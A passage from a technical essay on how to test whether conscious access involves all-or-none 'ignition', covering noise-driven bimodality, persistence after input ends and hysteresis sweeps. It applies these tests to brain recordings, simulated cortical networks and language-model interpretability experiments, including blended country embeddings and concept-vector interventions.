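- Karabay, Wilhelm and colleagues, in *Two Faces of Perceptual Awareness During the Attentional Blink*, found with the same kind of mixture analysis that awareness in the blink can be gradual. In a preprint of the work, Karabay, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported that the outcome depended on whether the two targets might compete for the same location.
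- Eiserbeck, Enge and colleagues, in *Graded Visual Consciousness During the Attentional Blink*, showed faces to 32 people. Both the visibility ratings and several components of the brain's response, including the late positive wave, were graded.
- *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* tested 112 adults on four tasks, one of which was the blink. A model with a single continuum of signal strength easily accounted for all four sets of data.

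These results make it hard to maintain that people always see all or nothing. They are weaker evidence against a switch in the brain, because a report can combine several contents. Suppose a word has four parts, and each part has an independent 50% chance of entering awareness fully and otherwise doesn't enter at all. On average, people would then see two parts on 6 trials in 16, one or three parts on 8, and none or all on only 2. Their visibility ratings would have a single peak in the middle, even though each part was all or nothing. Clustered ratings can also come from a continuous signal if people divide it into "seen" and "not seen" when they answer, so reports alone can't settle whether the underlying process is a switch.

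### How a function without memory makes two peaks

Brain recordings measure the process more directly, but two peaks in the distribution of responses across trials do not prove two states either. For example, take the memoryless function σ(20*z*), where σ is the logistic function and the threshold is at *z* = 0. Suppose the input varies from trial to trial, following a normal distribution with its mean at threshold and a standard deviation of 0.3. The output is below 0.1 when *z* is below −0.11 and above 0.9 when *z* is above 0.11. About 71% of trials fall in one of these two ranges, while fewer than 3% give an output between 0.45 and 0.55.

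How much noise does it take to split the output? The log-odds *L* of the output *p* are just 20*z*. If the input noise has standard deviation η, then *L* is normal with standard deviation *s* = 20η. Moving from *L* to *p* multiplies the density by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which piles trials up near 0 and 1. The logarithm of the density of *p* then changes with *L* at the rate

tanh(*L*/2) − *L*/*s*²

Close to *L* = 0, this is approximately *L*(1/2 − 1/*s*²). If *s*² is less than 2, the density falls on both sides of the midpoint, so there is one peak. If *s*² is greater than 2, the density rises on both sides, so the midpoint is a trough between two peaks. With the mean at threshold, the output has two peaks once the slope (the 20 in σ(20*z*)) times the noise exceeds √2. In this example the product is 6, and a noise of 0.071 would have been enough to produce two peaks.

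The function also passes the other checks. Its output varies most at threshold, where the standard deviation is 0.43, compared with 0.13 when the average input is 0.6 higher. When the average input rises from 0 to 0.3, the share of outputs below 0.1 falls from 36% to 9% and the share above 0.9 rises from 36% to 74%. The proportions change while the peaks barely move, as they would in a mixture of two states.

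A function that outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it can reproduce even the difference between heard and missed vowels. When its input is noisy, it outputs zero on every "missed" trial, however strong the vowel was, and on "heard" trials its output grows with the vowel's strength.

A steep late stage with noisy input could thus reproduce the main features of the recordings by Sergent and colleagues. The recordings show that responses divide into two groups after about 250 milliseconds, even without a task. They don't establish whether each group corresponds to a state that maintains itself.

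### Tracing the split to its source

Controlling the input noise can narrow down the explanations. In an artificial network, the experimenter can save the noise from each trial and replay it. In a listening experiment, the experimenter can play the same vowel in the same recorded stretch of noise many times. If each stretch always gives the same outcome, differences between stretches explain why outcomes varied across trials. If one stretch gives both outcomes, something inside the listener must vary too, perhaps attention or brain activity before the vowel. But a steep response curve can also turn such internal variation into two kinds of outcome, so this control can locate the source of the variation but can't distinguish ignition from a steep curve.

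Changing the amount of noise is more informative. The two peaks of σ(20*z*) merge once the noise at threshold falls below 0.071. But a bistable unit that starts near its unstable state still moves to one side or the other if it has enough time, even though less noise leaves it closer to that state. The experimenter should therefore reduce the noise and lengthen the trial together, and see whether two separate groups still form.

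A deep feedforward network can imitate this over a limited range. The outputs of the 20-layer copy of the bistable unit form two peaks until the noise falls to about 0.0001. Below that, they gather in the middle, and the network has no more layers to separate them.

The experimenter can also test whether early activity already determines the outcome by plotting late response against early response for only the trials at threshold. If the points fall on one steep curve, the later stages produced the two groups by amplifying small early differences. If trials with the same early response still divide into two groups, either noise entered later or the early measurement missed something important.

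In brains, the second of these possibilities is hard to exclude. An electrode on the scalp picks up a lot of unrelated activity, so early recordings will predict the outcome imperfectly even if the early state fixes it completely. In a noise-free forward pass, the complete set of activations at an early layer always fixes what happens in later layers, so the useful question is which part of those activations does so, for instance the strength of the content itself or the words around it.

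### Blended countries in a language model

The experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows why this question matters. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentence openings, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", each followed by a country's name. In place of the name, they inserted the blend (1 − α)*e*_B + α*e*_A, where *e*_A and *e*_B are the input vectors for the two names in a pair. They varied α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at that position in every layer.

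The state variable was the activation's position on the line between the activations for pure B and pure A, taken from the same sentence and layer. The sharp switch from one country to the other appeared from around layer 38, where the J-space begins to hold meaningful content. The state variable does not depend on the method that defines the J-space, so the sharpening is not an artefact of that method.

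The Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction in the activations. Moving an activation in that direction makes the model more likely, on average over many contexts, to produce that token now or later. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to rank the tokens that an activation favours. In the first layers, neither country ranked highly. A few layers later, a country ranked highly for clear inputs but not for ambiguous ones, and by layer 38 one ranked highly even for the most ambiguous blends.

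They also split the activation into the part along the two countries' lens directions and the part outside the J-space, and measured the 10–90% width of the switch in α for each. This width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42. It was somewhat smaller for the J-space part, which also reached its minimum at an earlier layer.

To look for bimodality, the researchers chose for each pair the value of α at which the average response favoured neither country, and plotted the responses to all the sentences. In early layers, values for both the J-space part of the activation and the rest clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, most of the J-space values lay near 0 or 1, while many of the others remained near 0.5. In later layers, both parts had two peaks, and the J-space part remained the more sharply divided.

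These "trials" are different sentences given to a deterministic function. Each sentence can shift the balance between the two countries, because attention brings information from its words to the blended position. One sentence might tip from Spain to Italy at α = 0.45 and another at α = 0.55. At α = 0.5, the first would be on the Italy side and the second on the Spain side, even if each responded along a smooth, steep curve.

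A small scatter in thresholds is enough to produce two peaks. A logistic curve with a 10–90% width of *W* has a slope of 4.39/*W*. If the thresholds of different sentences follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation replaces that of the noise in the noise calculation, and two peaks appear once it exceeds √2 × *W*/4.39, or about 0.32*W*. For a width of 0.1, that is just over 0.03.

Scattered thresholds would also explain why the J-space becomes bimodal before the rest. Suppose the scatter is 0.05, so that two peaks appear when the transition width falls below 0.155. In a layer where the width is 0.12 for the J-space part and 0.2 for the rest, only the J-space part would have two peaks. These numbers are illustrative, and Gurnee and colleagues do not present this analysis. But if the logic is right, the J-space becomes bimodal earlier because its transition is narrower, and the earlier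 bimodality is not separate evidence for ignition.

Continuity supports the same conclusion. By construction, the position on the line is 0 at α = 0 and 1 at α = 1. In a transformer that does not route tokens to alternative sub-networks, the activations change continuously with the blend, so every sentence must have some α that puts the activation halfway along the line. These halfway responses may occupy only a tiny range of α, but measuring each sentence in very fine steps around its own threshold would reveal them. The spread of those thresholds would also show whether scatter accounts for the two peaks.

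A better test of bimodality would use a single sentence, set α at that sentence's threshold, and add a small random vector to the blend on each run. The experimenter would then know how much noise was added and could reduce it step by step.

Gurnee and colleagues cautiously refer to "ignition-like effects" and note their resemblance to the stable regions that other researchers had found in transformers, a result that involved no workspace. In another analysis, they broke activations down into a large dictionary of learned features. The features in the J-space were active less often than average, at least in the second half of the relevant layers, but more strongly. They call this consistent with all-or-nothing ignition, but it adds little evidence for ignition because it is equally consistent with ordinary detectors that respond to rare things.

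No one has yet independently replicated the experiment with blended countries. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, reports a replication of the study's core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, but does not list this experiment. Swapping one J-space content for another changed the model's verbal reports weakly but in the right direction, and telling the model to think of something was moderately successful at bringing it into the J-space. The layers divided into blocks less cleanly than in the original study. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the model was weaker or because of mistakes in the replication. The reviewer accepts that the model has some kind of working memory for intermediate results but is not convinced of every detail of its structure, and warns that some findings may have other explanations or may not carry over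 to other models.

### The experiment with graded pictures

Dehaene and Naccache call their proposed experiment with graded pictures decisive. A model would pass the first part if its J-space had a contrast threshold that its early layers lacked. It would pass the second part if its J-space responses to a picture at that threshold fell into two groups across runs.

A memoryless function, with no self-amplification and no activity that outlasts its input, could pass both parts. Suppose contrast runs from 0 to 1 and each picture has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The early response is the noisy contrast *c*, and the late response is σ(40(*c* − 0.5)). On average, the early response rises in a straight line, while the late response goes from 10% to 90% over a contrast range of about 0.28. At a contrast of 0.5, the slope times the noise's standard deviation is 4, well above √2,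 so the distribution of late responses has two peaks.

Testing across runs raises a further difficulty, because a forward pass gives different responses only if something else differs between runs. That could be noise added to the picture, but a steep function can also split the responses to noisy pictures into two groups. The alternative is to have the model write some text, choosing its tokens at random, before measuring the J-space. But it might write "a dog" on one run and "a cat" on the next, and the J-space would follow what it had written, so the random choice of a word would have caused the split.

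Dehaene and Naccache also suggest testing for competition. If the workspace has limited room, whether a content gets in should depend on what already occupies it. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test by having the model copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, did not exclude each other. At tokens where one was prominent in the J-space, the other was too in 46% of cases, compared with 53% in a control that measured them in separate prompts. A concept and the answer to an arithmetic problem did compete, with corresponding figures of 9% and 29%. The share of trials in which the answer reached the J-space at all fell from 95% to 72% when the model also had to hold a concept in mind.

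This is evidence of limited capacity for at least one combination of tasks. But competition does not require lasting states either, because attention already divides a fixed total weight among the positions it reads from.

The graded-picture experiment would still be worth running. If the J-space responded in proportion to contrast, as the early layers should, that would count against a threshold for entry. Searching for two groups of responses adds less when the system is a single forward pass and the noise changes only the contrast. The experimenter can then measure the noise-free response curve and use it with the known noise to calculate whether the distribution of responses will have one peak or two, without running any noisy trials.

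## Testing whether activity outlasts its input

A steep function with noisy input can split its responses into two groups, but it stops responding when the input stops. Activity that continues well after its input ends therefore rules out a memoryless function. This alone doesn't show that feedback sustains the activity, because most systems take time to return to rest and a system can store information without keeping it active.

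### Timing the decay

The experimenter gives a brief pulse of input, returns the input to its resting value, and tracks the state variable until it is back at baseline. Pulse strength and length vary separately across trials, and some trials have no pulse. The experimenter measures how long the state variable stays above a criterion after the pulse ends.

If activity decays passively after the pulse, it follows *A*e^(−*t*/*T*), where *A* is the starting level set by the pulse and *T* is the time constant of the decay. It stays above a criterion *c* for *T* ln(*A*/*c*). With a criterion of 0.1, starting levels of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 give durations of 0.69*T*, 1.39*T* and 2.08*T*. Each doubling of the starting level adds 0.69*T*, and the duration never jumps. In an excitable system, the duration jumps at the threshold and is then nearly the same for all stronger pulses. In a system that is bistable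 at its resting input, the activity continues until something resets it.

A system can have several passive decays at once, and the slowest is the one to compare with. The experimenter can measure it by giving pulses too weak to trigger a burst and looking at the late part of the decay. Suppose one component has a time constant of 10 milliseconds and another of 100. After 50 milliseconds, the first has fallen to 0.7% of its initial size and the second only to 61%, so almost all that remains is the slow component. The weak pulses have to start from the same resting input as the strong ones, because feedback too weak to create a second state can still slow the decay near threshold.

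A passive stage can also produce a constant duration. Suppose a steep memoryless stage feeds a slow passive one. Pulses of the same length that are strong enough to saturate the first stage all have the same effect on the second, so the duration does not depend on their strength. Longer pulses produce longer activity, because the passive stage reaches a level of 1 − e^(−*L*/*T*) by the end of a pulse of length *L*, which is 0.10 for a pulse of 0.1*T* and 0.18 for one of 0.2*T*. A switch would reach the same level after both pulses, if both were long enough to trigger it.

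A late response may simply have taken a long time to arrive. If a momentary pulse passes through 11 stages in a row, each with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, activity at the last stage peaks 200 milliseconds after the pulse, even though no stage sustains its activity. Recordings from the earlier stages would show the pulse passing through them.

If every burst ends abruptly but at a different moment, the average over trials falls smoothly. If a burst still in progress has the same chance of ending in each millisecond, the average is exactly exponential and looks just like passive decay. The experimenter therefore needs to look at single trials, as in the search for two kinds of outcome.

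### A burst that ends by itself

In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, Dehaene and Changeux varied the length of the stimulus to a simulated network with four levels of areas connected in both directions. Stimuli long enough to trigger ignition but shorter than 230 milliseconds all produced about 230 milliseconds of activity. When the researchers disabled the connections from higher areas to lower ones, the duration of activity became proportional to that of the stimulus. The constant duration therefore depended on feedback between areas.

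A slow current ended the activity by making each neuron harder to excite the more it had fired. After 200 to 300 milliseconds, this adaptation outweighed the feedback. When Dehaene and Changeux set the current to zero, the activity went on practically forever. Changing this one parameter turned a network that produces temporary bursts into one with a lasting second state, much as freezing the recovery variable does in the FitzHugh-Nagumo model.

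For stimuli longer than 230 milliseconds, the duration of activity followed the duration of the stimulus again, because the neurons had already adapted. Activity lasts about 200 milliseconds after a 30-millisecond pulse ends, but only about 30 milliseconds after a 200-millisecond pulse ends, which could easily be mistaken for passive decay. An experimenter looking for such a burst should use short pulses and measure its duration from both the start and the end of the pulse.

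Dehaene and Changeux compare these results with an old finding that people judged all flashes shorter than about 130 milliseconds to last equally long, and judged longer ones more or less correctly. The resemblance is suggestive, but they leave open whether the cause is a brain-wide loop or something local to the visual system. Any test in people has the same uncertainty, because the early visual system may keep responding after the screen goes blank.

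At threshold, the same stimulus produced different outcomes. In 100 trials with a 15-millisecond stimulus, a first wave of activity travelled up through the areas on most trials, but a second wave, driven by feedback from higher areas, was either strong or absent. The average traces for the two outcomes were nearly identical until about 110 milliseconds after the stimulus, then diverged sharply. The minimum stimulus duration also depended on a current representing the brain's level of arousal. It was about 5 milliseconds at high arousal, 15 at a lower level and more than 30 at a level where the network had no spontaneous activity. A change in arousal during a session could therefore blur the jump in duration.

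The network also ignited without a stimulus. These spontaneous ignitions lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds, as evoked ones did, but nearly always began in the highest area and spread downwards. During a spontaneous ignition, an external stimulus produced only the first wave. At high arousal, spontaneous ignitions followed one another in a steady stream. They are the clearest case of self-sustaining activity in the model, because the after-effects of a stimulus cannot explain them. In an experiment, they would appear on trials without a pulse, which is a good reason to include such trials.

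### A lasting state in a simulated cortex

Klatzmann and colleagues based their model on measured anatomy. Anatomists had injected a tracer into one cortical area at a time. The tracer travels back along incoming axons, so the number of labelled cells in another area indicates how strongly that area projects to the injected one. The resulting strengths span five orders of magnitude. Klatzmann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.3, which reduces a 100,000-fold difference to a 32-fold one, because many weak connections would have had no effect at their raw strengths. The simulated activity depends on this choice as well as on the anatomy.

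Excitatory signals in the model act through fast AMPA receptors, with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, and slow NMDA receptors, with a time constant of 60 milliseconds. In the main version of the model, AMPA receptors carry all the feedforward excitation between areas, while NMDA receptors carry 80% of the feedback excitation and 91% of the excitation within an area. The fast receptors let a signal reach prefrontal cortex before inhibition can suppress it, and the slow ones help sustain activity there.

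The model passes the test of pulse strength. Klatzmann and colleagues injected currents of 200, 250 and 300 picoamperes into its primary visual area. The response there peaked higher with stronger currents and soon died away. On trials that counted as detections, activity in a prefrontal area reached the same sustained level for all three currents.

Slow receptors alone could not have produced this sustained activity. Frontal and parietal areas fired about 40 times per second in the sustained state. If that rate had decayed with the NMDA time constant, it would have fallen to 15 per second, the model's criterion for detection, in about 59 milliseconds. But the average rate over the last 500 milliseconds of the trial was still above the criterion, so feedback must have been sustaining it.

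The slow NMDA receptors mainly kept the firing rate realistic. When they carried only 20% of the excitation within areas, frontal and parietal activity persisted, but at an implausible 173 spikes per second. At 80%, the rate was 40. At 100%, the second stable state disappeared, apparently because some fast excitation is needed to activate the slow receptors.

Klatzmann and colleagues call their mechanism a "dynamic bifurcation" because the number of stable states changes during the trial. A longer pulse can trigger ignition when a shorter one of the same strength fails, because it gives activity more time to pass the unstable state. The ignited areas have no mechanism for ending the high state, so within a trial it ends only when the vigilance signal stops. This signal is a weak excitatory current to the upper three quarters of the cortical hierarchy.

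The model also predicted how receptors should vary across the cortex. When only association areas were bistable, the NMDA share of excitation fell from sensory to higher areas (*r* = −0.71 across 40 areas). It rose in the two alternative versions, one without bistability and one with bistability everywhere. Klatzmann and colleagues checked the prediction against receptor densities in 109 regions of the macaque cortex, measured by autoradiography, in which radioactive molecules bind to the receptors in thin slices of brain. The densities of NMDA and AMPA receptors per neuron both increased along the hierarchy, but the NMDA share fell, with a correlation of −0.81. When the researchers adjusted the model to match these densities, association areas still ignited.

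This supports the model's distribution of receptors, though human anatomical studies had already found a similar gradient. It is less informative about how long activity lasts. The adjusted model kept the assumed receptor shares for feedforward and feedback connections, which nobody has measured explicitly. A network with the same receptors plus the adaptation used in the 2005 model might fit the receptor data equally well but produce only a temporary burst.

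### How long ignition has to last

The two models differ in whether the ignited state ends by itself, but the theory permits both. In the 2026 lecture *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*, Dehaene predicts a sudden bout of metastable (sustained but not permanent) activity that lasts at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Dehaene adds that ignition should last longer when a person has to keep working with the information. A temporary second state therefore satisfies the theory, which doesn't require the lasting one in the model by Klatzmann and colleagues.

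Because the minimum duration is modest, duration alone is weak evidence of ignition. With a time constant of 60 milliseconds, activity that starts at eight times the criterion stays above it for 125 milliseconds without any feedback. An experiment on ignition therefore has to show that the duration does not depend on the pulse, or that activity outlasts the slowest passive decay by a wide margin.

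### Traces of seen and unseen stimuli

In *Brain Mechanisms Underlying the Brief Maintenance of Seen and Unseen Sensory Information*, King, Pescetelli and Dehaene (2016) tested how well brain activity preserves a stimulus that people do not see. Participants were shown a masked patch of stripes, kept its orientation in mind, and compared it with a second patch that came 800 milliseconds later. They also rated the first patch's visibility from 0 to 3. Sensors around the head recorded the brain's magnetic fields during the task.

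King and colleagues used these recordings to train decoders to distinguish trials with a patch from trials with only a mask. They trained a separate decoder for each moment, so each could be tested on activity from other moments. If the pattern of activity stays the same, a decoder trained at 300 milliseconds still works at 500. If information moves from one group of neurons to the next, each decoder works only near the moment it was trained on, even though every moment has a decoder that works. The method can therefore distinguish a lasting pattern from a wave like the one in the 11-stage chain.

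Even patches that people rated as completely unseen left a long trace. Between 100 and 250 milliseconds, the decoders scored 0.83 for unseen patches and 0.88 for clearly seen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Between 300 and 800 milliseconds, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.75. People also judged the orientation of unseen patches correctly 58% of the time, where chance was 50%.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the simple view that only activity from seen stimuli persists. Because they are averages, the score of 0.64 could also arise if 56% of the unseen patches left the full trace of a clearly seen one and the rest left none. Even then, more than half of the patches that people called unseen would have produced full, lasting activity, which would be just as hard for the theory to explain. The conflict is smaller if the trace carried little content. During the delay, the decoders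 could not reliably identify the orientation of unseen patches, although a separate analysis found a slight bias towards it. There were also few unseen trials, because people gave the lowest rating to only about 7% of the patches.

Another result favours ignition. The patch's contrast affected decoding scores early on but not during the delay, when they varied with visibility instead. A switch would produce roughly this pattern, because its late activity depends on the outcome and not on the strength of the pulse. However, the experiment used only three contrasts, and contrast did not reliably affect how well people judged the orientation, so the range may have been too narrow to show a late effect.

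In the lecture, Dehaene says that a decoder in this experiment generalised over 50 milliseconds for early stages and 315 milliseconds for late ones. It generalised over 288 milliseconds on unseen trials and 447 milliseconds on seen ones. He concludes that seen and unseen trials separate in an all-or-none way only as a first approximation. An unseen stimulus may pass through nearly all the same stages as a seen one, with a smaller amplitude and a shorter duration. He now describes ignition as a fast divergence between two trajectories.

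This description fits the data better, but it is also easier to satisfy, because passive decay lasts longer too when it starts from a higher level. With a time constant of 230 milliseconds, doubling the starting level would add the extra 159 milliseconds. Ignition could still differ from passive decay in how sharply the trajectories diverge and whether any trials fall between them, so the durations need the single-trial analysis that Sergent and colleagues applied to vowels.

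Information can also outlast activity. In *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, people had to remember where a target had appeared. On seen trials, its location could be read from activity at the back of the brain until about 800 milliseconds. The signal then came and went during the delay, with no continuous activity, although people were meant to hold the location in mind throughout. A temporary change in the strength of connections could carry information across such gaps, and later activity could retrieve it. Checking only whether information is present at the end of a delay therefore can't show whether activity lasted through it.

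### A plateau or a moving path

Recordings from monkeys give a cleaner contrast. In *The threshold for conscious report* (2018), van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues trained monkeys to look at a faint, flashed stimulus if they had seen it and at a separate dot if they had not. Reported stimuli produced strong, sustained activity in frontal cortex, while unreported ones produced weaker activity that quickly decayed. We would expect this pattern if activity sustains itself only beyond a threshold.

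The two reports required different eye movements, so some of the sustained activity may have encoded the planned movement. Listening without a task avoids this problem. In Sergent and colleagues' passive session, late activity still outlasted the vowel by about half a second.

The monkeys sometimes reported a stimulus when there was none. On these trials, average activity climbed gradually, which looks more like slow accumulation than ignition. Dehaene attributes the climb to abrupt ignitions that began at a different time on each trial. This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without single-trial recordings clear enough to show each start. Averaging smooths abrupt starts as well as abrupt ends, and the 2005 model ignites spontaneously.

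Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, argue that the activity behind conscious perception keeps changing rather than settling into a steady state. They showed a faint striped patch for 33 to 67 milliseconds to 11 people, who saw it on about half the trials. They reduced the signals from 273 magnetic sensors to five numbers and tracked these as a position moving through five-dimensional space. They used only fluctuations slower than 5 cycles per second.

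On seen trials, the position moved fastest about 400 milliseconds after the patch appeared, and its speed returned to baseline after about a second. Seen and unseen trials differed most at around 500 milliseconds, when the position was still moving near top speed. If the brain had settled into a stable state, the speed should have dropped while the difference remained large.

These findings count against a simple plateau in slow activity, but not against a self-amplifying burst, because an excitable system also keeps moving until it returns to rest. A wave through a chain of stages would look similar, and the experiment did not vary the strength of the stimulus once each person's threshold was set. The paths of seen and unseen trials had also begun to separate about 700 milliseconds before the patch appeared, so part of the later difference may have come from the brain's earlier state. In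 faster activity, at 5 to 15 cycles per second, Baria and colleagues found that movement instead slowed on seen trials between about 250 milliseconds and 1.25 seconds, which suggests that some activity became more stable while the rest was changing.

Longer stimuli raise a different problem, because experience continues for as long as the picture is in view. For *Distinct ventral stream and prefrontal cortex representational dynamics* (2023), Vishne, Gerber and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of ten people with epilepsy. In sensory regions, the pattern that represented a picture stayed stable while people looked at it. In frontal and parietal regions, the picture's content was readable only briefly after the picture appeared. The Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025) generally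 found no ignition in prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, although supporters of global neuronal workspace theory had predicted it.

A brief frontal burst fits the idea that ignition is a temporary state that admits new information, but it fits less well with the idea that a content is conscious only while the frontal part of the workspace sustains it. Frontal neurons might store the content in a form that the recordings miss, but then this test could no longer check the requirement that activity be sustained.

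### Storage in a transformer

The difference between storing and sustaining matters even more in a transformer, because later positions can retrieve content that nothing has sustained. At every position, each attention layer stores a key vector, which helps determine how strongly later positions attend to that position, and a value vector, which holds the information they retrieve from it.

The order of the layers limits how many times a concept can be copied from one position to another. Suppose an experimenter adds a vector for a concept such as the sea to the residual stream after layer 30 of a 60-layer model, at four token positions, and then stops. The text that follows is fixed in advance. At all later positions, layers 1 to 30 compute exactly what they would have without the addition, because information never moves down the layers. Higher layers can copy the concept to later positions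 through the stored keys and values, but each copy takes at least one layer, so at most 30 copies can happen in a row.

So in a text that the experimenter supplies, no content can renew itself indefinitely. Counting tokens does not reveal how often the model has renewed it, since a single copy can span any distance. Nor is there a passive decay to compare with, although something similar happens when the text gets longer. If attention scores the concept's position higher than each of *N* others by an amount *s*, that position receives a share

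e^*s* / (e^*s* + *N*)

of the attention. With *s* = 6, the share is 80% among 100 other positions, 29% among 1,000 and 4% among 10,000. The retrieved content fades even though the stored vectors have not changed.

The same formula can also produce what looks like a threshold and a plateau. Among 100 other positions, the share rises from 10% to 90% as *s* rises from 2.4 to 6.8, then levels off near 100%. If a stronger concept vector also raises *s*, weak additions will leave almost no later trace, and all strong ones will leave nearly the same trace. So in a transformer, a later trace that doesn't depend on the strength of the pulse is not evidence that a content sustains itself.

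### Adding a concept, then blocking the way back

Interpretability researchers already add concept vectors and block attention between chosen positions, but using these methods to test for self-sustaining activity, as described here, is still only a proposal.

The experimenter first adds the vector at a few positions and tracks the concept's strength at later ones, for instance in the J-space. In a second run, the experimenter blocks attention to the altered positions from some later point onwards, in every layer. Whatever remains of the concept beyond that point must come from copies at the positions in between. In a third run, the block also covers those positions. The concept should then vanish if it has not affected the text after that point, so this run mainly checks that the block is complete.

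A network can copy a concept repeatedly without regenerating it, because each copy can be weaker than the last. If each copy keeps 90% of the previous one's strength, about 12% of the original strength is left after 20 copies. To test for regeneration, an experimenter can add the concept at several strengths and compare each relay's input with its output. If a concept at half strength returns to full strength while a very weak one disappears, the network is pulling the concept's strength towards one of two levels, full or zero. Over a limited number of layers, that would resemble the effect of positive feedback.

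When the model writes its own text, the sea vector may lead it to write about waves, and the word "waves" then enters the bottom layer and brings the concept back. To isolate this effect, the experimenter can give the model's text to a fresh copy that never received the vector, where any trace of the sea comes from the text. The experimenter can also give the original model neutral text after adding the vector, so that any trace comes from stored keys and values.

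Suppose the concept has a strength of 0.8 in the original run, 0.7 in the fresh copy and 0.1 with neutral text, compared with zero in a run with neither. The model would then be rebuilding the concept mainly by reading its own words. Following the J-space in these runs could show whether it holds a content between tokens or recovers it from the text, which removing its contents did not settle.

A further control would replace one sentence of the generated text with a neutral one. If the concept of the sea returns only when the model can attend to the earlier sentences, the model is retrieving it from stored context. If the concept does not return even then, the loop depended on the latest words. Telling the model not to mention the sea is a weaker control, because a text can suggest the sea without naming it.

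### Swapping the input of a depth-recurrent model

A depth-recurrent model allows a test much closer to the one in brains. It updates its state by

*h*(*n* + 1) = *R*(*h*(*n*), *e*)

where *h* is the state at all token positions, *R* is the repeated block and *e* is the embedded prompt. Models such as Huginn-3.5B feed *e* in again at every iteration. As long as it stays there, persistence means little, because the model can derive the content afresh each time. Rahbar's measurements over Huginn's iterations leave this possibility open.

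The experimenter runs a few iterations with a prompt about the sea, then ends that input by replacing *e* with a neutral prompt of the same length, without resetting the state. This is safer than setting *e* to zero, which may never have occurred in training. The difference between this run and one that uses the neutral prompt from the start shows how much of the sea prompt's effect remains. Making the swap after 4, 8 or 16 iterations varies the length of the pulse, and using a blend of the two prompts before the swap varies its strength.

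The comparison with passive decay is more exact here than in a brain. Once the model has settled under the neutral prompt, the experimenter can disturb its state slightly and measure λ, the factor by which the slowest-decaying part of the disturbance shrinks at each iteration. With λ = 0.95, 19% of a small disturbance is left after 32 iterations, so a trace that lasts that long could still be passive decay. If the sea's strength instead levels off at the same value after pulses of different lengths and strengths, the model's own dynamics are sustaining it.

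The experimenter should swap the prompt at all positions at once and complete the test before the model writes a token. Otherwise, keys and values computed from the old prompt could restore the activity it produced, and the test would again measure storage. The experimenter could also check the procedure on networks where it is already known whether activity outlasts its input, such as the linear and bistable recurrent units that De Geeter and colleagues trained. The swap remains a proposal for depth-recurrent language models.

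Because persistence depends on the resting input, a negative result would need to hold across several neutral prompts. Activity representing the sea might disappear under a prompt about tax law but persist under one about the weather.

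## Testing for hysteresis by raising and lowering the input

A system may have a second stable state only at some inputs, so a test at one resting input can miss it. A sweep covers the whole range of inputs. The experimenter raises the input in small steps without resetting the system, lowers it through the same steps, and records the inputs at which the response switches on and off. A bistable system switches off at a lower input than the one at which it switched on.

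A slow response can also produce a gap between the two switching points, because it lags behind the input in both directions. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the sweep at several speeds.

### How slowly to sweep

Without feedback, the one-unit model follows its input with a delay of about τ. If the input changes by *r* during each τ, the response reaches its midpoint at an input *r* higher than it would without the delay on the way up and *r* lower on the way down, which leaves a gap of 2*r*. Feedback too weak to create a second state makes the unit slower and the gap larger. The table gives the calculated gap between the two inputs at which activity crosses 0.5, for three strengths of feedback.

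| Change in input per τ | No feedback (*w* = 0) | Weak feedback (*w* = 3.8) | Bistable (*w* = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1.11 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.845 |

As the sweep slows, the gap shrinks towards zero for the first two units and towards 0.83 for the bistable one. The value 0.83 is the distance between the folds of the bistable unit's response curve. Its gap is wider in faster sweeps because decay and drive almost cancel just past a fold, so the unit changes slowly while the input keeps changing.

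With weak feedback, a sweep ten times slower does not always make the gap ten times smaller. Without the third and slowest sweep, someone could draw a straight line through the other two down to zero speed, find a gap of more than 0.01, and mistakenly report a narrow loop.

In a noisy system, sweeping too slowly can hide a real loop. Suppose noise knocks the unit with *w* = 6 out of either state about once every 7,000τ when the input is −3, the middle of the band. Escape from either state gets easier as the input nears the edge of the band where that state disappears. By the standard formula for noise-driven escape over a barrier, a sweep at 0.0001 per τ will typically switch the unit on at about −2.89 and off at about −3.11, a gap of only about 0.2. At 0.00001 per τ, the input takes 83,000τ to cross the band, so the unit has time to switch back and forth. Its response, averaged over many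 sweeps, is then nearly the same in both directions.

Slower sweeps can shrink the gap between the rising and falling curves of a noisy switch, just as they shrink a gap caused by lag. Single sweeps help to distinguish the two, because a noisy switch jumps, at a different input each time, while a lagging response changes gradually. The best sweep speeds are slow compared with the system's passive decay and fast compared with its spontaneous switching. In a brain, there may be no such speeds. In an artificial network without added noise, only rounding error and computing time limit how slowly the experimenter can sweep.

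### A switch in frog eggs

Biologists found a clear case of hysteresis in the cell cycle, after a dispute much like the one over ignition. A dividing cell alternates between interphase, when it copies its DNA, and mitosis, when it separates the copies. The protein cyclin B triggers mitosis by binding to an enzyme, Cdc2. Earlier experiments on frog eggs had shown that Cdc2 turns on abruptly when cyclin passes a threshold. Béla Novak and John Tyson explained the jump as a bistable switch, since active Cdc2 promotes its own activation. Goldbeter, who had worked on the tagging enzymes with Koshland, fitted the same data with a model that had no hysteresis.

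To test for hysteresis, Sha, Moore and colleagues measured the cyclin threshold in both directions in *Hysteresis drives cell-cycle transitions in Xenopus laevis egg extracts* (2003). They used the contents of crushed eggs, which continue to go through the cell cycle in a test tube. To control the amount of cyclin, they stopped the extracts from making proteins and added a form of cyclin B that the extracts could not break down. In one set of samples, they stopped protein production during interphase. In the other, they first waited an hour, until the extract's own cyclin had driven it into mitosis.

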